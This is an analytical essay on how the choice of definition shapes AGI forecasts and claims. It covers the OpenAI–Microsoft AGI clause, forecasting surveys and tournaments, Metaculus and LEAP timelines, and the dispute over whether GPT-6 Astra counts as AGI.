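OpenAI uses GDPval, a set of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, to test its models on paid work. Expert judges compare a model's presentations, spreadsheets and other products with those of professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, from December 2025, reports that the model beat or tied with the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. It worked more than 11 times as fast, at less than 1% of the cost.

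This looks like "most" work, but the charter does not count ties, and someone had already specified each task. An accountant also has to find out what the client needs and deal with the consequences of the work later. Models score much lower on other tests of office work. On GDP.xlsx, a set of professional spreadsheet problems from the company Surge AI, the best score was 38.3%, from Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-6 Astra scored 22.9%. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models need more of it. Still, the difference suggests that whether a model meets the charter's definition would depend heavily on who chose the sample of work.

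### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

The charter's vagueness became a commercial problem once contracts depended on whether AGI had been achieved. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI spoke of licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

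The $100 billion profit threshold came from a 2023 agreement between the companies, which the news site The Information reported in December 2024. The figure was roughly the total profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors.

The agreement referred to a system's *ability* to earn a sum of money, so someone would have had to judge its prospects before the profits arrived, which seems harder than checking a sum already earned. The amount was based on OpenAI's promises to investors, not on intelligence, so more generous promises would have made the definition of AGI more demanding.

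Profit also depends on competition. If three companies had equally capable systems, they might cut prices until none earned much, whereas a company with no rivals could grow rich from a narrow product. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the profit test for a similar reason, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has used an even looser test of this kind. R&D World reports that he told Lex Fridman AGI already existed, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. An agent could pass his test with one lucky app, even if it could not keep a company going for a year.

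When OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on the expert panel in October 2025, they also made less depend on its verdict, and in April 2026 they removed the remaining links:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
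| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models for programmers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The panel would decide whether AGI had been reached, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not explain in their October announcement what definition it would apply. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition and process remained the same.

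OpenAI's April announcement (2026) does not mention AGI. It says that the revenue payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was.

*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a September briefing in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that no contract depended on the term AGI any longer. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler took as an admission that it had become a marketing term. Two companies with a great deal of money at stake had tried a profit figure and then a panel before settling on calendar dates.

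### What one failed task would change

If a searcher finds something that people can do and a system cannot, the effect on an average score or an economic threshold depends on what the task is:

| The system cannot | Points lost in the ten-ability score | Effect under the charter's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Work out which way a paper windmill will turn | 2 at most | None |
| Keep a musical beat | 1 | Very little, since few jobs require it |
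| Remember anything from one day to the next | 10 | Possibly decisive |
| Clean a hotel room | 0 | Some, since people do this for a living |

Failing the windmill puzzle would lower the system's score by two points only if it revealed a general failure of visual reasoning. If the system could solve every other puzzle of that type, a grader might not deduct anything. Finding this failure could still matter to someone whose threshold is 100%, because graders can add better tests as they find them.

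Under an economic threshold, the searcher would have to show that the failure affects enough paid work to keep the system below the threshold, so quick refutations are rare. Showing that a system misunderstands windmills can take five minutes, but showing that it cannot manage a building project takes months of observation.

None of the four failures would have counted under the $100 billion test if the system could still earn the money. Failures at unpaid work would not count under the charter either, unless someone assigns that work a value. A system that could not comfort a frightened child would lose credit for what nurses and teachers do, but perhaps not for what parents do at home.

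### Should a definition tolerate gaps?

People preparing for the effects of AI have a strong reason to accept a definition of AGI that tolerates gaps in a system's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that could engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and another that could attack power grids and financial systems. They also describe "Recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research and development without people. Such a system could transform the world even if it lacked some human abilities, such as keeping a beat.

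Businesses can often work around gaps as well. Davis points out that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what people did. Online shops, for instance, need fewer cashiers, although nobody built a machine that could do everything a cashier does.

The case against is that one missing ability can keep a machine from doing whole jobs. Suppose every job consists of 15 different tasks, and a system can do 90% of all tasks, with its failures spread at random. It can then do every part of a job only

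$$0.9^{15} \approx 21\%$$

of the time. In practice, failures cluster. If they all involved musical instruments, the system could still do nearly every job outside music. A system with no long-term memory might do 90% of the tasks in almost every job and be unable to hold any of them for a week.

How much this matters to workers depends partly on demand. If ten accountants have an AI that does 90% of their work almost instantly but cannot do the rest, each can produce ten times as much. If clients want no more accounting than before, one accountant can do it all and nine lose their jobs, even though the AI still cannot do the last 10%. If clients want ten times as much, all ten stay. Once the AI can also do the last 10%, the firm no longer needs any of them, however much accounting its clients want.

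## How the definition changes the forecast date

A forecaster with one settled view of how AI will progress can still give several dates for AGI, because the last few per cent of human tasks may take years longer than the rest. Suppose the share of human tasks that a system can do follows a logistic curve, which climbs slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8t}}$$

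Here *t* is the number of years since the share was 50%, and 0.8 is the growth rate per year. At this rate, the ratio of tasks the system can do to tasks it can't grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The system reaches 90% after 2.7 years, 99% after 5.7 and 99.9% after 8.6. It never reaches 100%, so a definition that allows no gaps gives no date.

| Share of tasks required | Years after 50%, rate 0.4 | Rate 0.8 | Rate 1.6 |
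|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | 17.3 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 99.99% | 23.0 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| All | Never | Never | Never |

An adversarial definition gives a date once it has a stopping rule. If searchers stop after trying 300 random tasks, a system on the middle curve reaches an even chance of passing them all after 7.6 years. If they try 30,000, it takes 13.3 years. Trying a hundred times as many tasks therefore delays the forecast date of AGI by nearly six years, although the system improves at the same speed in both cases. Skilled searchers who look for weak points would cause a similar delay with far fewer attempts.

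The definition matters less when progress is fast. Moving from 90% to 99.9% takes almost 12 years at the slowest rate in the table but three at the fastest. People who disagree about the speed of progress will therefore also disagree about how much the definition matters.

There is little empirical data on this. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025. They found that AI improved broadly and steadily, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas, and they project a success rate of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030.

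Those two figures imply a logistic rate of about 0.35 a year. At that rate, moving from 90% to 99% would take nearly seven years. But two points cannot establish a curve, and both predate the 2026 models. The workers also judged whether the output was minimally sufficient, a lower standard than most definitions of AGI use. A 70% success rate could mean that AI always succeeds at 70% of tasks, or that it succeeds at every task 70% of the time. An adversary would find gaps much more easily in the first case.

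### One tournament, four milestones

The best evidence about definitions comes from people who forecast several versions of advanced AI at about the same time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Eighty of them were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments on shorter questions, and 89 were experts on AI or other risks. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares their forecasts for four milestones:

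- **Advanced AI.** One system reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions well in many fields, does well on interview-level programming problems and learns Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play.
- **Bostrom's word.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.
- **AGI.** Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or AI has changed the world as profoundly as that would.
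- **Transformative AI.** World economic output in some year is more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

The superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the four tests by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AI could replace human labour by 2070. They apparently thought a long conversation, two kinds of exam and a video game were far easier than doing all human jobs. They gave transformative AI an even lower chance, so a typical superforecaster must have thought that machines could replace human workers without making the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

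The definitions probably account for most of the difference between the AGI and transformative AI forecasts, because the same people answered both questions in one survey, under the same conditions. Their effect is less clear in the comparison between advanced AI and AGI, because the conditions differed. Forecasters gave the 2060 date during the tournament, where they worked in teams and could win prizes, but gave the 13% in a later survey, which they answered alone and with no reward for accuracy. Some may also have answered the survey after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, though that would more likely have raised their estimates than lowered them.

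One question appeared in both the tournament and the survey, which gives a rough check on the effect of the prizes. Superforecasters put the chance of 15% growth in any year up to 2100 at 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The prizes and teamwork seem to have made little difference on that question, although people may have remembered their earlier answers. Incentives probably don't explain the much larger gap between the forecasts for advanced AI and AGI.

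Wording had a clearer effect. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). The two extra years can hardly explain the gap, so some people seem willing to agree that AGI will arise by a given date without putting the chance at 50% or more.

Some answers were also inconsistent. In the survey, the superforecasters' median probability of 15% growth was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. A difference of a few percentage points between two definitions may therefore mean little when the probabilities are this small.

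In the Bostrom question, Bostrom decides whether AGI has arrived. A straight line between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a 42% chance that he will have affirmed AGI by 2070, more than three times their 13% for AGI itself. He could reasonably call a system AGI even if it were too expensive, or too poor at physical work such as plumbing, to replace human labour.

### When the definition cannot explain the gap

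The tournament's advanced AI question was harder than Metaculus' "weakly general" question and easier than its "general AI" question, because it used some of the harder question's requirements but not others. When the tournament closed in October 2022, Metaculus' medians for those two questions were 2028 and 2040. If definitions alone explained the differences, the tournament's date would have fallen between them. The superforecasters said 2060 and the experts 2046, which are at least 20 and six years later, respectively, than definitions alone can explain.

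Samotsvety's forecasters, who also used an adversarial Turing test, disagreed with the superforecasters even more sharply. In January 2023 they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. The XPT superforecasters' 90% range for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, implying about a 5% chance that it would arrive before 2035. Both groups had good forecasters who had to imagine a machine passing a difficult conversation test.

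Some of this is real disagreement that discussion does not remove. Over the four months of exchanging arguments about a written definition, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while among the AI specialists it rose by 35%. There were only nine specialists, so one person's change of mind could account for much of the rise, but the discussion clearly didn't produce agreement.

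### All tasks and all occupations

Differences in definition may not explain most of the well-known gap between two forecasts in a survey of AI researchers, although they appear to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The two questions went to different participants from the same pool of researchers.

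| Aggregate forecast | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The difference of 69 years is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Running a company for a decade is itself a task in the ordinary sense of the word, so the added difficulty of combining tasks over a long career should affect both forecasts. In both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore roles such as jury service, where being human is an advantage, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

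They do not know what caused the gap, which was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. One possible cause is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is the order of the questions. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automatable, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then had to name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. This was a small adversarial search, and people who have just thought about why a machine couldn't be a midwife, for example, will probably give a later date than people who have only read the phrase "every task".

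Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. Sarma and colleagues, who are professional analysts, wrongly describe the forecast for all occupations as requiring economic deployment. Busy researchers could have misread the question the same way, and their forecasts would then have included decades for regulation and habit to delay adoption.

### Two ways of asking for a date

The survey's forecasts also depended on how Grace and colleagues phrased the question, even when the definition stayed the same. They asked half the respondents for the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. Under the definition that covers all tasks, respondents who named years reached a 50% chance in 17 years on average (2040), while those who named probabilities reached it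 in 34 (2057).

The raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) show a similar split. For machines doing all tasks, the median person who named years put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the median person who named probabilities gave a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. For all occupations, people who named years put a 50% chance 70 years away, while people who named probabilities gave a 10% chance within 50 years.

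Analysts also have to combine thousands of answers into one date. They can't simply average the years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities in each calendar year. Adamczewski used the median probability and combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations, reasoning that the two are nearly the same event. Adamczewski's method gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

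Combining the two questions makes sense if their answers differ mainly because of wording, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the combined date of 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement, and very little that the median is better than the mean. He also found evidence that people have reported researchers' date for tasks, 2047, far more widely than their later date for occupations, although the two questions are almost the same.

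The researchers disagreed regardless of the method. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Opinions about automating all occupations were especially divided. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put the probability near zero and another put it near certainty, so few people held the median view.

### Metaculus in mid-2026

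In July 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for its "weakly general" question and 8 November 2030 for its "general AI" question, which has a harder checklist. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the first and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the second. About 1,800 people had forecast the first and 1,900 the second. Many probably forecast both, but Metaculus combines everyone who answers each question, so the two groups are not identical.

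The gap between the medians was a little over three years, down from about 12 in October 2022. On the logistic curve, a faster rate of improvement brings all the thresholds closer together, so the gap would shrink if forecasters now think AI is improving faster. Metaculus may also have narrowed the gap by dropping the minimum score in every subject, which made the harder question easier.

A related forecast suggests that the later date depends heavily on what is on the list. When 357 people forecast the delay between a weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, their median was 28 months. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for a system that can assemble a model Ferrari. Adding medians is a rough method, and different people answered the questions, but some forecasters may well expect a superintelligence to exist before anyone has given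 it a suitable robot body and a car kit.

In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a machine passing Barnett's long, informed, adversarial Turing test was 10 May 2029. Forecasters at that time also gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the test in the Kapor–Kurzweil wager before 2030. The date for Barnett's test lies between those for the two checklists, but it came from only 175 people and was recorded nine months before the checklist forecasts. Subtracting it from November 2030 therefore does not show that the other items on the harder list would take 18 months.

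In June 2026, the Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI was 23 June 2028. Over about five weeks it moved almost ten months earlier, though the definition did not change. That shift is a quarter of the gap between the forecast dates for the two checklists.

### LEAP's 2050 and what it measures

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

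This definition combines two of the rules compared earlier. The system can fail one task in ten within an occupation, but it must pass in every occupation. A system that beats nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers is therefore still not AGI if it is a mediocre air traffic controller.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives, as its main result, a median expert forecast of 2050 for the arrival of AGI. That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On the same assumption, experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

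The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and the halfway point between them is about 2057. This estimate is only approximate because it treats separate medians as if they were one person's beliefs, but the assumption alone seems to make the headline date about seven years earlier.

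The panel was also forecasting when more than half of LEAP's panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, not when it would first exist. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2040 but expects colleagues to dispute it for five years should answer 2045. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers criticised an earlier LEAP question for the same feature. The institute's report had presented 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but experts had predicted the share of panelists who would say that rapid progress had happened. The institute corrected the wording.

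A smaller problem is that a footnote to the 2026 results describes AGI as a system that outperforms *the top human performance* on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a field is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, so anyone quoting 2050 should use the fuller definition in the main text.

### The AI Futures Project's 2027

A few months later, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, gave a much earlier date for something harder. It uses milestones based on what an AI company would choose to do. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

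On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

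The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland's group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman researcher would arrive. A straight-line projection of the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave a date by the end of 2027, while a projection based on how much more work staff said they did with AI gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

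They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. All of these methods also depend on one company's recent progress continuing. But the difference in definitions can't explain why their dates are so much earlier than LEAP's. Top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best experts, whereas LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile and may fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. If both groups agreed about the technology, LEAP's date should therefore be earlier.

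Other differences push LEAP's date later. The system must be on sale, it must not be too expensive, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. LEAP's forecasters also had to allow for wars, regulation and deliberate pauses, while Lifland and colleagues excluded any substantial slowdown. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate appeared. Together, these differences seem unlikely to add more than several years, so most of the gap of two decades or more is probably real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

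The choice of definition makes little difference to the forecasts of people who expect very fast progress, as the AI Futures Project's dates show. Its earlier milestone, the "automated coder", is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it to write code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. By August, when the project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again, his median for a superhuman researcher was only about the end of 2028. He expects AI to speed up its own development, which would make progress faster as systems approached the harder milestones. His dates for replacing programmers and replacing researchers are therefore only months apart, whereas a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament could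 put decades between two definitions of advanced AI.

### Who answers the question

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Both groups answered the same question with the same deadline, so the gap of 52 percentage points comes from differences between the people surveyed.

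It is less obvious who is right. Anthropic's employees see more of what the newest models can do, but they also chose to work at a company whose success depends on such models, and many own shares in it. They also use AI for work that suits it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults. Over half the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work they do now, while only 5% of American workers thought this about their own work. That last gap partly reflects differences between the jobs, because a programmer and a roofer could agree about the technology and still give different answers.

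Neither superforecasters nor experts always give later dates. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but their median date, assuming it does, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The panels and definitions differed, so this doesn't show how far any individual moved, but applying a fixed correction for superforecasters' caution would be unwise.

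### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2047 or 2060, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few settled forecasts to judge how reliable its methods are. But people have made many predictions about benchmarks, revenue and particular tasks, and most of those about AI's abilities underestimated how fast it would progress.

LEAP's own survey contained one such miss. The panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters'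 was 2028.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including some of his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. The result favors the view he argued in 2025, that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but his own forecasts were also too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

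The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The researchers' forecasts for AGI-like milestones may have the same bias, and they also seem only loosely connected to the researchers' expectations about particular tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for 32 specific tasks moved an average of one year earlier, while the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. A broad forecast that moves by decades while the forecasts for its parts hardly move probably reflects a general impression of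 AI more than a calculation about which tasks remain.

Forecasters can also be too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after more data became available. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was too cautious about revenue from early on. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's annual rate at that time at around $65 billion.

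Forecasters on the easier Metaculus checklist first expected AI capabilities to arrive far later than they did, and then expected the question to resolve too early.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general" AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 |
| October 2022 | 2028 |
| February 2025 | 2026 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the Metaculus median was at one point as early as January 2026. That month passed with the question still open. In February 2025, the median was 2026, and forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that a system would qualify by 2025. AI was then improving faster than most forecasters expected, but the question could not be settled while the Atari game and the Turing test had not been passed.

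Forecasts about the economy have done better than either. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there hasn't been one. Bringing AGI dates forward to match the errors on benchmarks is reasonable for a definition based on test scores, such as the average over ten abilities, but much less so for one that requires the world economy to grow by 15% in a year, where the forecasters who expected slow change have so far been right.

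## Did AGI arrive in September 2026? One model judged by several definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, OpenAI's president and the head of its main chip supplier had both linked the model to the arrival of AGI, and people who agreed about Astra's test results were arguing over whether to call it AGI.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was cautious at first. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said "we're into the AGI era now". He thought most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

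At the press briefing on 3 September he went further. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term.

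On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Fox Business). He was replying to a claim by the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, that the town was "the birthplace of AGI". *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had not yet booked the revenue from the 400,000 chips mentioned in Huang's post.

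Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, quotes Huang saying in March that "AGI has already been achieved", more than five months before Astra's release. The test he had in mind then was a billion-dollar app made by an AI agent. He gave no test in September, so it is unclear whether he had changed his standard or was repeating his earlier claim.

Brockman came a little closer to a definition, but neither of these two descriptions sets a threshold for AGI. The Next Web says he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". He also told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and that how engineers make it remember is a detail.

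### How researchers replied

Gary Marcus responded within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and, as quoted by Forrester, was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Huang plainly did, but that does not make him wrong.

Marcus had set out a more substantial objection before the release. OpenAI had announced that Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems, and some enthusiasts concluded that AGI or even the Singularity had come. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accused them of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. He argued that mathematics is a special case because a program can check a proof, so developers can produce endless training examples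 that they know are correct. Nobody can check a military strategy this way. In the same post, his frequent co-author Ernest Davis asked how many problems OpenAI had tried. Ten solutions from ten attempts would be astonishing, but ten from several thousand would also reveal a lot about what the model can't do.

After the launch, Marcus called Astra a genuine advance. In comments reprinted in a Physics Forums thread, gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model builds symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, since he had argued for years that AI needed them. He still expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and he complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts an early look at Astra but not sceptics. His complaint is serious under an adversarial definition, because sceptics have the strongest motive to look for gaps.

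Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, replied in nearly the same terms as the adversarial definition. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he would eat his hat if people could not find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra cannot. He gave no example, so this is a prediction, not yet a refutation.

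Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that she did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But an unstable definition can't support a "no" any better than a "yes", so this is a reason to withhold judgement. Her questions about "generally smarter than humans" are harder to dismiss. She asked which humans OpenAI meant, what the system had to be smarter at, and which tools and memory it could use.

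Even people who had worked on AGI for decades disagreed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because people can ask a model that has mastered language to do an open-ended range of things. By that standard, AGI arrived years before Astra. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people after reading far less than they do, instead of consuming the whole internet. Astra clearly fails that standard. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. That would not disqualify it under most definitions based on human ability. He also said the model lacks a creative spark, which would count against it under those definitions if someone could devise a task to test for it.

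### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has a conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. The society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

The Society's list goes well beyond the usual benchmarks to include the coffee test, the employment test, robotics, self-driving cars and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. Astra's published results cover several of the proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had evaluated it directly on others. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models.

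The Navier–Stokes proof came from OpenAI's unreleased model, and the Society did not credit Astra with it, but noted that Astra had turned it into a formal version that a computer could check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous best of 240.

### Strong in mathematics, weaker in office work

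OpenAI published Astra's scores on dozens of tests. A selection shows how much they vary by kind of work:

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model OpenAI listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8%, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2%, Claude Opus 5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Operating a computer | 59.3% | 55.5%, Claude Opus 5 |
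| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 57.9% | 55.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% | 65.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| GeneBench Pro | Biology | 37.1% | 32.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol |

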